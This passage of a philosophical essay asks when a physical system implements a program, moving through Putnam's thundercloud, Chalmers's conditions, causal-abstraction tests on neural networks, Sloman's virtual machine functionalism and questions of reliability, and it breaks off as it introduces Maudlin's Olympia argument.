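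### Chalmers's stronger conditionals

Chalmers made this requirement part of the definition of implementation in his reply to Putnam. Putnam's cloud satisfies a weak conditional, which records only that every time the cloud was in state *a* between 12:00 and 12:07, it went on to state *b*. Implementation requires what Chalmers calls a strong conditional, that if the cloud *were* in *a*, however it got there, it would go on to *b*.

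Putnam's cloud fails this requirement even for the changes it went through, because a slightly different gust at 12:03 could have carried it into a total state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. It also fails for changes that never came up. An automaton may have further states, C and D, that this run does not visit, and Putnam's construction provides no physical states to stand for them. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam had matched only a trace of the automaton, the states of a single run.

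On David Lewis's analysis of causation, *a* caused *b* only if *b* would not have happened without *a*. To decide that, we ask what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which *a* is absent. Putnam, who had anticipated a complaint about counterfactuals, objected that similarity between worlds is vaguer than the notion it is supposed to clarify. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't depend on similarity, because they require that all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in *a* lead to *b*, whether or not those situations resemble the actual one. The law of gravity is general in the same way. It would not be a law if masses attracted each other only from 12:00 to 12:07 today because of some oddity in their surroundings.

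The "nearly all" is necessary because a lamp with a smashed bulb stays dark however its switches are set, and a blow to the head interrupts most trains of thought. This leaves some vagueness about which circumstances count as normal, but no more than the claim that a kettle boils water does.

### A watch and a pebble

Chalmers then showed that strong conditionals are not enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, by which he means a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states without repeating any, whatever its surroundings do. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is in. A thundercloud would have both if it contained a watch that counts seconds without ever restarting and a pebble with a number scratched on it.

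Under the following mapping, the watch and the pebble together implement an automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A.

| Watch | Pebble marked 1 | Pebble marked 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |

If the pebble is in fact marked 1, the pair goes through ABAB and never enters C. But C has a physical counterpart, the watch at 1 with the pebble marked 2. If the pair were in that state, it would move to the watch at 2 with the pebble still marked 2, which counts as A, as the rule requires. From any cell of the table, the pair moves down one row to the letter the rule requires. With enough possible marks and an endless watch, the same method works for every finite-state automaton that takes no input, including any such automaton for thought.

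This is a serious concession, because the watch and the pebble satisfy every counterfactual in the definition. Chalmers attributes the problem to the kind of automaton involved. An automaton with no input, whose states have no parts, can only move along a line of states until it enters a loop. A person, by contrast, would have done something different this afternoon if the phone had rung.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and a second works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. They behave identically, but most people would say that only the second tests for primes. Chalmers shows that if the first machine also has a dial and keeps a list of all its inputs, it satisfies every conditional in the description of the second, because each possible list can stand for whichever state the second machine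 would have reached after those inputs. By the same reasoning, any two people disposed to behave alike would have the same mental life, provided each carried a dial and a video camera. Putnam's charge that functionalism collapses into behaviourism would then be almost correct.

### States with separate parts

Chalmers responded by requiring states to have parts. The total state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values, such as those of x, y and z. Its rule specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values of all or a few of the parts. To implement the automaton, a physical system needs a separate region for each part, and every combination of values in those regions must lead to the combination that the rule prescribes. These automata can't compute anything that finite-state automata can't, but a physical system has to meet stricter conditions to implement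 one.

The watch and the pebble don't meet this condition. If the watch stands for x and the pebble for y, no third thing responds to both. If x, y and z are all facts about the watch and the pebble together, they don't have separate regions. Separate regions matter because they let the parts vary independently. An experimenter can give x the value it had at noon and y the value it had at ten past, and see what z does. If someone has only labelled the states that occurred in one run, there is no reason to expect z to respond correctly to such combinations.

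The definition also covers a woman lying awake in a dark, silent room, because there are still countless facts about what her other neurons would do if a given neuron were in a different state. Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't meet the definition. Chalmers grants that computation depends on the observer in one harmless sense, because a computer or a brain implements many automata at once and we choose which to talk about. That choice doesn't affect which automata it implements.

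Chalmers found a gap in his own definition. A system could have three parts, each of which copies the entire contents of all three at every step. Each part then contains the whole history of the system, so we can give each possible record whatever label the program requires. This works for mixtures too, because every new mixture produces a new record with its own label. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. A system with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers concluded that no physically possible system would qualify in this way. He still thought the definition should exclude even hypothetical systems of this kind, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he left the details open.

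A kitchen scale shows that the gap is wider than this. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, describes a scale with a separate spot for each of several weights, each twice as heavy as the one before. Eight such weights can represent any number from 0 to 255 in binary, and the pointer shows their total. If prime pointer positions stand for "yes" and all others for "no", the scale apparently tests numbers for primality. Each weight has its own region, all 256 combinations lead to the right answer, and nothing grows.

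It obviously doesn't, because the scale only adds, and the person who labels the pointer positions must already know which numbers are prime. Mallah argues that the mapping is sorting the combinations into the right groups, which the system should do. He proposes that the physical state standing for a part must reveal no more about the earlier values that determined it than the part's value does. Our lamp meets this requirement. When it is dark, we learn that at least one switch is open but can't tell which, and "z is 0" tells us just as much. The pointer fails because a reading of 17 reveals the position of every weight, whereas "yes" reveals only that their total is prime. Mallah adds that the physical state standing for one part must not reveal the present values of the other parts, which serves the same purpose as requiring separate regions.

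This excludes the scale, the watch and the pebble, and the system that copies everything. Real machines can still qualify, even though a lamp may glow very slightly more brightly when one switch is warm, because Mallah groups physical values into ranges that do not overlap. Any brightness above a certain level counts as "on", and we ignore finer differences. Such ranges would not work for the scale, because the primes are scattered among the other numbers.

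### Testing neural networks by intervention

These questions became practical when researchers tried to find out what trained neural networks are doing. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs are right, and afterwards nobody knows what method the network uses. But researchers can read and change every number in it, which they cannot do with a brain or a cloud.

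Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this research to define implementation. They describe both the physical system and the program as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for how each variable depends on others. An intervention replaces one of these rules, in the simplest case by holding the variable at a fixed value. Implementation then requires a mapping *t* from the states of the system to the states of the program, and a mapping *w* from interventions on the system to interventions on the program. For every intervention *i* that *w* covers, the following must hold:

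*t*(result of running the system after *i*) = result of running the program after *w*(*i*)

In the three-part example, we can open switch x, wait, and translate the state of the lamp into a value for z. We can also set x to 0 in the program and work out z from the rule. The two answers must agree. The droplets fail this test because the program gives 0, while the value we get from the cloud depends on the weather. Geiger and colleagues think their definition captures the idea behind Chalmers's, and his automata fit easily into it.

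One of their examples is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, each either matching or not, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect. An obvious program compares the pictures within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. A neural network can learn the task, and researchers wanted to know whether it had learned this program. They could not find separate groups of units for the two comparisons, because trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. But they found the comparisons after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer. This is like describing a ship's position by its distance to the north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

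Chalmers had a similar worry. Requiring separate regions is too strict even for ordinary computers, which may move data from one place in memory to another while a program is running. A reasonable definition has to allow some translation between the physical parts and the parts of the program, but it is difficult to decide how much.

### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

If there is no limit on the translation, the definition becomes nearly empty. Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), and they summarise their result as showing that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues, whose definition the result affects, describe it as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's older ones.

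The theorem has five conditions. It must be possible to list all the inputs, even if the list is endless, as it is possible to list texts and digital images. Different inputs must lead to different states in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must have enough units in enough layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. The network must also already give the right answer to every input. The theorem covers only interventions that set a variable to a value it could have had on some input or as a result of other such interventions.

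The last of the five conditions makes the theorem weaker than the slogan. The theorem implies that a network which solves a task implements every algorithm that solves the same task, provided the algorithm fits. It does not imply that a network for recognising cats implements a chess program. This resembles Putnam's claim that anything with the right behaviour implements any automaton with that behaviour. Unlike Putnam's construction, however, this one still holds under interventions on separate parts.

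The proof gives each layer new coordinates, each of which is a single real number that encodes the layer's complete state. This is possible because the states that can arise can be listed, while there are too many real numbers to list. One of these coordinates can then stand for any variable in the algorithm, since it contains everything needed to work out the variable's value. This is like Chalmers's system, in which every part holds a copy of everything, except that the copies are stored in the endless decimals of a number instead of filling the universe. A physical computer can't store endless decimals. A unit that stores its value in 16 bits can distinguish at most 65,536 values, so the construction generally won't work on real machines, although a cruder version may.

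Suppose an experimenter intervenes by combining the coordinate for one variable, taken from one input, with the other coordinates, taken from another input. This combination may never occur when the network runs normally, so the mapping has to specify which network state it represents. In the proof, the mapping assigns it a state from which the network will go on to give the output that the algorithm prescribes for this intervention. Choosing that state requires first working out what the algorithm prescribes. The network therefore passes the test because whoever constructed the mapping has already run the algorithm, just as whoever labeled the kitchen scale had already identified the primes.

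Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks, using a flexible kind of reversible neural network as the mapping. They measured how often an intervention on the network produced the output that the algorithm prescribed. In the picture-pairs task, they could get above 80% even with an untrained network whose connections were random. They then gave language models sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. None of the models could do this before training, and the two smallest never learned to, yet every model matched the algorithm perfectly when its connections were still random.

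These experiments go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They also make it hard to believe that the match reveals what the network is doing, because a network with random connections uses no method for naming recipients. Geiger and colleagues play down the practical threat on the grounds that the required mappings were strikingly difficult to find, but that is true of only one of the three algorithms for the picture-pairs task, for which accuracy stayed near 50%. For the other two, the flexible mappings came close to perfect accuracy on a trained network.

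### Which mappings to allow

The simplest remedy, which has some experimental support, is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. As the largest language model learned to name recipients, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible mappings were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they cannot turn it into an argument. There is evidence, however, that some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear mapping can recover. Allowing only linear mappings may be a good working assumption for engineers, but it would be strange if a creature had no thoughts just because its neurons encoded information nonlinearly.

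Another remedy is to test a mapping on cases that were not used to construct it. This is like fixing the mapping before the storm, and it exposes some of the false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But the test is not sufficient, because the result of more than 80% for the untrained network came from held-out examples. A sufficiently flexible mapping can learn the algorithm itself, and it will then succeed on new cases for the same reason the algorithm does.

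Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the theorem. On their view, any mapping that gives an experimenter reliable control of the system is enough for implementation, even a contrived one, but only some implementations explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and contrived mappings rarely help with that. This view is sensible for scientists, who can choose the description that suits their purposes, but much less attractive for the production version of the strong AI thesis. If implementing a program is enough for having thoughts, then systems that implement it in a contrived way have thoughts too, even if those implementations explain nothing. If only explanatory implementations produce minds, then whether something thinks seems to depend on what somebody wants to explain, which is close to what Searle said about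 computation.

A defender of the production version therefore needs a limit that does not depend on anyone's interests. Mallah's rule about revealing too much is the right kind of limit. It would exclude the mappings in the proof, since each of their coordinates reveals the entire state of a layer. But on a strict reading, it also seems to exclude the rotated coordinates that work so well for trained networks, because the same units carry several variables at once in those networks too. Mallah concedes that his basic rules are too conservative in some ways, and he relaxes them for certain cases.

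A more promising test may be what the rest of the system can do with a labelled state. Suppose we want a bell to ring whenever z is 1. With the two switches and the lamp, a light sensor is enough. With the kitchen scale, the bell has to ring whenever the total is prime, so we would have to build a device that recognises primes, which shows that the scale didn't contain one. In a mechanism that really runs a program, the later parts respond to the difference between 0 and 1 without anyone having to work it out for them. The test has a vague boundary, because every sensor does a little work and there is no obvious point at which it does too much, but it still distinguishes a light sensor from a machine that does the whole computation.

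Critics of the strong AI thesis can't simply apply the theorem to a thundercloud, because the proof starts from a network that gives the right answers and a cloud doesn't give the right answers to anything. They might still argue that a cloud satisfies one of the five conditions, since particles moving by the laws of classical physics lose no information. If somebody found a version of the theorem for systems without outputs, it would apply to clouds whose mappings are free to vary. The accidental match with which the thundercloud argument began is different, because somebody fixed the mapping before the storm. Under that mapping, x is the charge on one particular droplet and z is the charge on another. When the experimenter reverses x, z does not follow the rule, wherever we draw the line between acceptable and contrived mappings.

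## Perception, action, and the interaction of beliefs, motives and plans

The rule "z is next 1 if x and y are both 1" could be part of a program for almost anything. A program for thought would need parts that play the roles of perceptions, beliefs, motives and plans, and these parts would have to affect one another in particular ways. We can use an ordinary errand to see what those ways are and whether a cloud has anything like them.

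### Taking an umbrella

Ruth is at home and has to post a parcel before five o'clock. She sees rain on the window and comes to believe that it is raining. She wants to stay dry, so she plans to take the umbrella from the hall, and she takes it. Halfway to the post office the rain stops. She closes the umbrella and walks on.

Suppose that before a storm somebody writes down this run and assigns one droplet to each state: seeing rain, believing that it is raining, wanting to stay dry, planning to use the umbrella, and holding it up. A positive charge on a droplet means that Ruth is in that droplet's state. A real program would need many parts for each state, but one droplet each is enough here. By luck, the droplets then gain and lose charge in exactly the order in which Ruth's states come and go.

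Ruth's belief depends on what she sees, and therefore on the weather. She would not have formed it on a dry afternoon. It also depends on her other beliefs. If she had known that a window cleaner was working upstairs, the same drops on the glass would not have convinced her. In the cloud, the "belief" droplet becomes positive a second after the "seeing" droplet does, but only because an ice crystal has struck the "belief" droplet.

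The cloud might, however, happen to contain one link that resembles perception. Thunderclouds build up charge where ice and hail are forming, so the charge on a droplet could depend on whether rain is on the way, much as a barometer reading depends on air pressure. But the charge would not be a belief, and neither is the barometer reading, because a belief also has to have the right effects.

One of these effects is that the belief persists. When Ruth turns away from the window to look for her shoes, she no longer sees the rain, but she keeps believing it is raining until she gets evidence that it has stopped. The droplet may also keep its charge for a while, but it loses the charge in some later collision, whether or not the rain has stopped.

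Ruth's plan depends on the belief and the desire together. If she had held the same belief but wanted to get wet, she would have gone out without an umbrella. If she had wanted to stay dry but thought the sky was clear, she would have left the umbrella in the hall. The plan also depends on other beliefs, such as where the umbrella is and when the post office closes. The "plan" droplet becomes positive at the right moment, but it would have done so whatever charge the "belief" and "desire" droplets had carried.

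The belief also has effects outside the errand. Because Ruth thinks it is raining, she shuts the skylight, leaves the washing indoors and telephones a friend who was going to cycle over. Her one belief helps to explain all three actions. For the cloud to match them, more droplets have to acquire the right charges at the right times, and each time this happens is another coincidence.

Ruth's plan then guides what she does. If the umbrella is missing from the hall, she looks in the car, because her plan is to have an umbrella and the hall was only the first place to look. Her actions change what she perceives next. With the umbrella up, she feels no drops on her face, and when it goes quiet overhead, she looks out and sees that the rain has stopped. One belief changes, and her plan changes with it. She still wants to stay dry and still thinks the post office closes at five, and she keeps walking.

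This selective revision is probably the hardest part for a cloud to reproduce. The "belief" and "plan" droplets lose their charge at the right moment, while the "desire" droplet keeps its own. But if an experimenter had intervened to keep the "belief" droplet positive, nothing would have kept the "plan" droplet charged. The cloud therefore hasn't revised a plan, even though the sequence of labels matches what would happen if it had.

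### Belief-like and desire-like states

Sloman (1996), in *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, gave a general account of what Ruth has and the cloud lacks. He argued that the only well-defined meaning of "computation" comes from the Turing machine, the simple abstract device Turing used to define what a procedure can calculate. He thought this meaning was too general to explain minds, because many computations involve nothing mental and some are not even processes. A completed calculation, for example, is an abstract structure, like a proof, and exists whether or not anything carries it out. Sloman therefore wanted to combine the idea of computation with that of a machine, in which one thing makes another happen.

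Sloman's analysis begins with systems that have independently variable, causally interacting sub-states. A sub-state is a state of part of the system, such as Ruth's belief about the rain, which she can have or lack while most of her other states stay the same. A mind's sub-states have different causal roles. Some are belief-like, some are desire-like, and he allows for many other kinds.

A thermostat has one belief-like state and one desire-like state. A metal strip bends as the room's temperature changes, so its shape is belief-like. The position of the dial is desire-like, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to bring the room to the temperature set on the dial. Someone can change either state separately, by turning the dial or by holding a candle near the strip. When McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats, he was describing something real, even if Searle was right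 that "belief" is a generous word for it. The thermostat's belief-like state can only be about the room's temperature and is only used to control the heating, while Ruth's belief about the rain can combine with almost anything else she thinks or wants.

A cloud meets Sloman's condition of independent variation but fails his condition of causal interaction. If the droplets' charges behave like tossed coins, any combination can occur, but the charges don't interact in the way the labels require. A weather house has the opposite problem. In this Alpine ornament, a little man with an umbrella comes out when the air is damp and a little woman comes out when it is dry, because a strand of gut twists with the humidity and turns the bar on which both figures stand. The man's umbrella depends on the weather more reliably than Ruth's does. But his coming out is a single state, which somebody might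 describe as perception, belief, desire and action all at once. Nothing in the weather house can vary while the rest stays the same, so nobody could make the man stop minding the damp, or make him believe wrongly that it is dry while he still wants to keep his hat clean.

Sloman also asked what makes a sub-state *about* something. He argued that in certain systems, including simple computers, some sub-states have a meaning for the system itself as well as for the people who look at it. For instance, a number in a computer's memory may be the address of another place in the memory, and the machine uses it to fetch what is stored there whether or not anyone interprets the number. The droplets' labels have a meaning only for people who have read the list.

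Part of this meaning comes from structure. The logician Alfred Tarski had defined truth for formal languages by pairing names and predicates with objects and properties, and Sloman used a similar correspondence between a system's states and the world. He distinguished it from isomorphism, which is a perfect part-for-part match. For example, Ruth's belief that there is no milk in the house can be true even though nothing in the house matches the missing milk.

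Structure alone always leaves several possible meanings. Suppose an agent has states R, W and U. When R is on and the agent is outdoors, W comes on unless U is also on, and the agent acts to keep W off. R, W and U might stand for rain, being wet and having an umbrella up, but the pattern fits fierce sun, getting burnt and having a parasol up equally well.

Causal loops through the environment reduce the number of possible interpretations. If R comes on when water runs down the window, and turning U on puts a sheet of nylon between the agent and falling water, the parasol interpretation no longer fits. But Sloman held that some indeterminacy always remains, because causal links are complex and can share pathways. Ruth perceives rain, hail and a neighbour's garden hose through the same eyes and ears, and there may be no fact about whether a small child who says "rain" means rain or any water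 that comes from above. So the account does not require perfectly definite thoughts, which even people may not have.

In the lucky cloud, the umbrella interpretation is no better than the parasol one, or than one in which the droplets are deciding where to move a bishop in chess. The only reason to prefer the umbrella interpretation is that the person who wrote the list intended it.

### Virtual machine functionalism

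Sloman later developed these ideas with the philosopher Ron Chrisley. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), they called their position virtual machine functionalism. A virtual machine, such as a spreadsheet, is a machine that exists because a program is running. The spreadsheet's parts are cells that contain prices, quantities and totals. An engineer who opened the computer would find voltages but no cells, and the voltages that correspond to a given cell may move from one chip to another while the spreadsheet is open. Raising a price still causes the total to go up, and someone trying to find out why an invoice is wrong will do better to look at the cells than at the voltages.

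Sloman and Chrisley contrasted their view with what they called atomic state functionalism. On that view, a mind is in one total state at a time, and each total state is defined by the inputs that lead to it, the outputs it produces and the total state that follows. Ruth at her desk would be in a single state that included the rain, the parcel, the post office and whatever song was in her head. If the song stopped, she would be in a different state. Only total states have causal roles on this view, so her belief about the rain would have none of its own. It would just be a feature shared by an enormous number of total states.

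Thirty sub-states that are each present or absent give 2³⁰ total states, or a little over a billion. An atomic description lists what follows each total state. A description of the virtual machine lists the thirty sub-states and their effects on one another. Both can predict what Ruth will do, but only the second shows that she took the umbrella because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry, and that the song was irrelevant.

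This is close to Chalmers's reason for moving to combinatorial-state automata. But his automata have a fixed list of parts that all change in step, while the sub-states of the virtual machines Sloman and Chrisley had in mind can appear, disappear and change at different speeds. For example, Ruth's desire to stay dry has lasted since childhood, she formed her plan to use the umbrella this afternoon, and what she sees changes several times a second.

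Putnam's mapping can make a cloud match an atomic description, because it only has to find one physical state for each total state in a run. But it doesn't give the cloud a counterpart to Ruth's belief as something separate from the rest of her mind. For that, the cloud would need a condition that was present whenever she had the belief, whatever else she was thinking, and that had the belief's effects in all those cases. This gives a functionalist good reason to describe minds in Sloman and Chrisley's way, even apart from the question about clouds.

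Virtual machine functionalism does not by itself determine which virtual machines have minds. A spreadsheet has independently variable parts that interact, but nobody thinks it wants anything. Sloman recognised this and called for a theory-based classification of architectures (the ways a system's parts fit together) and the kinds of process each makes possible. He also left open whether some mechanisms useful for intelligence are not computational at all. A defender of the strong AI thesis can therefore use his account to explain what the cloud lacks, but not to show that a program can supply everything a mind has.

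### A score for rocks and rivers

A recent proposal compares systems by looking only at what they put out. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a physical system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can give to distinct inputs, and C(S) is the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does nothing to shorten the description of the other. The logarithm is to base 2 in Choi's examples, so a system with eight independent outputs has a log N of 3.

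A rock has at most one independent output, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it scores 0 here as it did on Zenil's test. A river responds to slope, but Choi points out that its flow down a 31-degree slope is almost entirely predictable from its flow down a 30-degree one, so it also scores close to zero. Searle's wall, supposedly running WordStar, gets the same score because typing on it produces no text.

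The score can also distinguish two ways of getting answers right. A table of all the products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. Multiplying larger numbers requires a larger table, which has a lower density. The multiplication method taught at school takes about 800 bits by Choi's estimate, including the single-digit table, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for numbers with *n* digits is about 6.6*n*/800, which has no upper limit. Choi says a system *knows* a domain when the number of its outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length.

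A cloud is again a harder case. Because it is sensitive to small disturbances, it may have a huge number of outputs at a fine enough level of detail, none of which helps to predict the others. But a description at that level has to cover every droplet, which makes C huge as well. A fixed set of droplets also can't give an unlimited number of outputs, so by Choi's standard the cloud knows nothing. This result seems right, although it has little to do with whether the droplets interact as beliefs and desires do.

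Choi's measure compares how much a system can do with the length of its description. It deliberately ignores whether the outputs are correct, which depends on the task, and Choi excludes consciousness from the definition. A machine that copies punched tape of any length gives a different output for every input and has a short, fixed description, so it apparently knows copying in Choi's sense. That may be acceptable for a measure of generality, but it makes the measure a poor guide to whether something has beliefs and motives, because the copier needs neither. A wall's score of zero also cannot show that the wall isn't thinking, since a person who can neither hear questions nor answer them gives no outputs in response to distinct inputs either. Choi could reply that the measure depends on the level of description, and that at the level of neurons this person's brain has plenty of outputs.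 That is a good reply, but it requires examining the inside of the system.

### Dreamers, paralysed people and brains in vats

Ruth's errand suggests that a mind needs perception and action, but a critic can object that many thinkers have had neither. During the sleep that brings the most vivid dreams, the brain stem blocks nearly all movement, and sleepers perceive little of their surroundings. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move hardly anything except his left eyelid. He composed a book in his head and dictated it by blinking as someone recited the alphabet. If the eyelid had failed too, he would still have been composing, but nobody would have known. Philosophers also imagine a brain in a vat, kept alive in nutrients without its body. If thinkers can do without perception and action, the critic can argue, then lacking them doesn't show that a cloud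 can't think.

Sloman and Chrisley allowed for such cases, in which states and processes in a virtual machine are disconnected from its inputs and outputs, temporarily or even permanently. This makes little sense on the atomic view, because there inputs and outputs distinguish one state from another. But if a sub-state is defined partly by its effects on other sub-states, it can keep having those effects without any input or output. An outside observer may be unable to detect it, just as the people around Bauby could not see him choosing an adjective.

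So a dreaming Ruth can think that it is raining, want to stay dry and look for an umbrella without leaving her bed. Her dream-belief still helps to cause her dream-search, but the links are looser than when she is awake, and she may feel no surprise when the umbrella turns out to be a trombone. In some stretches of dreaming, the links may be so loose that it is doubtful whether she is planning anything. The account should predict this if interaction is what matters, and it seems to fit how people describe their dreams.

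The brain in a vat is a slightly different case, because in the usual story a computer feeds signals into its sensory nerves and reads the signals that would have gone to its muscles. When the brain tries to put up an umbrella, the computer stops sending it the feeling of raindrops. The brain therefore has causal loops through an environment, but that environment is the computer. On Sloman's account of meaning, this raises the question of whether the brain's thoughts are about rain or about whatever in the computer produces the signals, and the answer may depend on whether the brain once had a body. This question gives no reason to doubt that the brain is thinking about something.

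If someone switches the computer off, the brain loses those loops too. A brain that had once belonged to Ruth could presumably still think about rain, because past contact with rain shaped its present states. A brain that had formed by accident and never had any contact with the world would, like Swampman, have no history, and it could not even begin to acquire one. Perhaps it would have thoughts with hardly any definite content, like R, W and U before anything ruled out the parasol. Without an environment, it is less certain what a mind's states are about, but those states can still affect one another.

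The cloud can also illustrate the reverse case. Suppose an engineer gives it a sensor and a working limb by connecting a rain gauge to the "seeing" droplet, so that rain gives it a positive charge, and connecting the "holding the umbrella" droplet to a motor that puts up an umbrella. By luck, the droplets in between do everything on the list, and the umbrella goes up shortly after the rain begins. An onlooker would say the cloud had noticed the rain. But the gauge affects only the first droplet and the motor responds only to the last, so the umbrella would have gone up even if the gauge had stayed dry.

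| | Links with the world | Links among inner states |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth on her errand | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth dreaming | Almost none | Yes, though looser |
| Cloud with a gauge and a motor | Only at the two ends | No |
| Cloud alone | No | No |

Most people will say that the dreaming Ruth has thoughts, and will be no more inclined to say that the cloud thinks once it has the gauge and the motor. If they are right, its lack of internal interaction disqualifies the cloud. Someone might answer that dreamers and paralysed people count as thinkers only because they could perceive and act if circumstances changed. Bauby's motor cortex was intact, for instance, and a repaired nerve would have let him move again. The objection has some merit, but a repair would help because the inner links are still there to be reconnected, whereas connecting the cloud to the gauge and the motor made no difference.

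Internal interaction is necessary for thinking but not sufficient, since the spreadsheet has it too. The case for requiring it is stronger for some mental states than for others. It is hard to explain what a plan is without mentioning that it guides what comes next, and a belief that could never combine with any desire or other belief would hardly be a belief. A brief flash of pain or of red seems more self-contained. Functionalists would require interaction for these sensations too, but someone who rejects functionalism about sensations could accept everything said about Ruth's umbrella and still wonder whether a lucky cloud might feel a twinge of pain.

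### How reliable a mind has to be

Ruth is not very reliable. She sometimes sees the rain, wants to stay dry and still walks out without the umbrella because she is thinking about the parcel. She has also left three umbrellas on buses. The lucky cloud, by contrast, followed its list without a mistake. If the production version of the strong AI thesis requires states to produce one another reliably, a critic can ask how reliable the process must be and whether people would meet that standard.

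Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, discussed two ways a system can be unreliable. The man in Searle's Chinese room might get tired, bored or contrary, or make a mistake, and then the answers would be wrong even though the rule book was right. A lookup table, which lists an answer for each question in advance, is unreliable in what Sloman called a deeper way, because nobody can count on it to deal with something its author didn't anticipate. A table whose only entry is "rain: take umbrella" has no answer when hailstones the size of eggs are falling and the only thing to hand is a bucket. Ruth has never been in this situation either, but she knows what hail does and what buckets are like, so she puts the bucket on her head.

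Making the table longer does not solve this problem. Choi considers a table that stores one reply to every possible conversation of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. It would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and it would still have no reply to a conversation of 101 words.

Sloman thought that less rigid programs have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Human-like performance on any finite set of tests does not justify assuming that a system would be convincing in other situations. He therefore thought it risky to ascribe beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, as Turing's test does, and recommended considering how a thing works, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance. The cloud with its motor is an extreme example, because it performs perfectly for as long as its luck lasts, and its record would look better than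 Ruth's.

The link between Ruth's belief and her plan is therefore better measured by how much difference the belief makes than by a record of successes. Let *p*₁ be the probability that she takes the umbrella if something makes her believe it is raining, and *p*₀ the probability that she takes it if something makes her believe it is dry. The strength of the link is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If she remembers the umbrella on nine wet days out of ten and takes it by mistake on one dry day in twenty, the strength is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Her neighbour carries an umbrella every day of the year, whatever he believes about the weather, so the strength for him is 1 − 1 = 0 even though his behaviour is perfectly regular.

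For droplets that behave like tossed coins, the strength is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The cloud has no link of the required kind, not just one that is too weak, so a defender of the production version can exclude it without saying where the threshold is. Real droplets do influence one another, but those influences vary with the wind and should roughly cancel out over the range of possible weather.

They might not cancel exactly, and someone could object that 0.02 is still more than zero, but thinking takes more than one link. If each state in a chain affects only the next one, the strengths multiply. Over the five links from the weather to Ruth's being dry, a strength of 0.85 at each leaves 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the weather still has a considerable effect on whether she is dry. A strength of 0.02 at each leaves about three parts in a billion. Even a short train of thought in such a cloud would be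 indistinguishable from noise, and a long one would need links much stronger than the 0.85 in Ruth's case.

People manage long trains of thought by checking and repeating things. Choi notes that someone who multiplies reliably with pencil and paper will fail without them, although she applies the same rules, because the paper holds the partial results. Brains also have many neurons doing similar jobs, which matters because a single connection between two neurons often fails to pass a signal on. Three independent parts that are each right with probability 0.9 will produce a correct majority with probability 0.972. If each part is right with probability 0.51, it takes about 13,500 of them to reach 0.99, and at 0.5 no number is enough. A very unreliable part can therefore contribute to a reliable mind, but only if it makes some difference and the other parts are organised to use it.

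There is probably no exact degree of reliability at which a mind begins. People pass gradually into sleep, drunkenness and delirium, and at some point it becomes doubtful whether a person is still planning anything, even if she is still muttering. Sloman was relaxed about borderline cases. He argued that even computers without any AI program have a significant subset of the characteristics of human understanding, and that disputes over whether a machine *really* understands are about a definition, though he thought an ethical question would remain. The definition hardly matters to how a nurse should treat a delirious patient, but it is less obvious what to say about a machine with about as many of the characteristics.

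This kind of vagueness is no special problem for machine minds, but reliability makes the phrase "in virtue of its program" awkward. The same program can run on a reliable computer and on one whose memory fails every few seconds, but the links between its states will be weaker on the second. Sloman conceded that slips and tiredness in the Chinese room support Searle's claim that a mind requires machinery with the right causal powers. He did not accept Searle's other conclusions, and the need for reliability does not suggest that the machinery has to be alive. A defender of the strong AI thesis can say that a computer that keeps failing is not running the program, but then running a program requires reliable machinery, which no program can guarantee.

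## Can machinery that is never used make a difference?

Ruth's belief about the rain differs from the charge on a droplet mainly in what would have happened otherwise. If she had believed it was dry, she would have left the umbrella in the hall. She didn't, so the parts of her brain that would have dealt with a dry afternoon may have done nothing all day. This leads to an objection to the production version of the strong AI thesis. Suppose two machines do the same things for five minutes and differ only in parts that stay still throughout. If counterfactuals settle which of them is running a program for toothache, one may be in pain while the other feels nothing.

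### Maudlin's Olympia

The philosopher Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this worry into an argument that three claims cannot all be true.

- **Sufficiency.** For any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and an input such that anything running that program on that input has the experience while it runs.
- **Necessity.** Nothing has an experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
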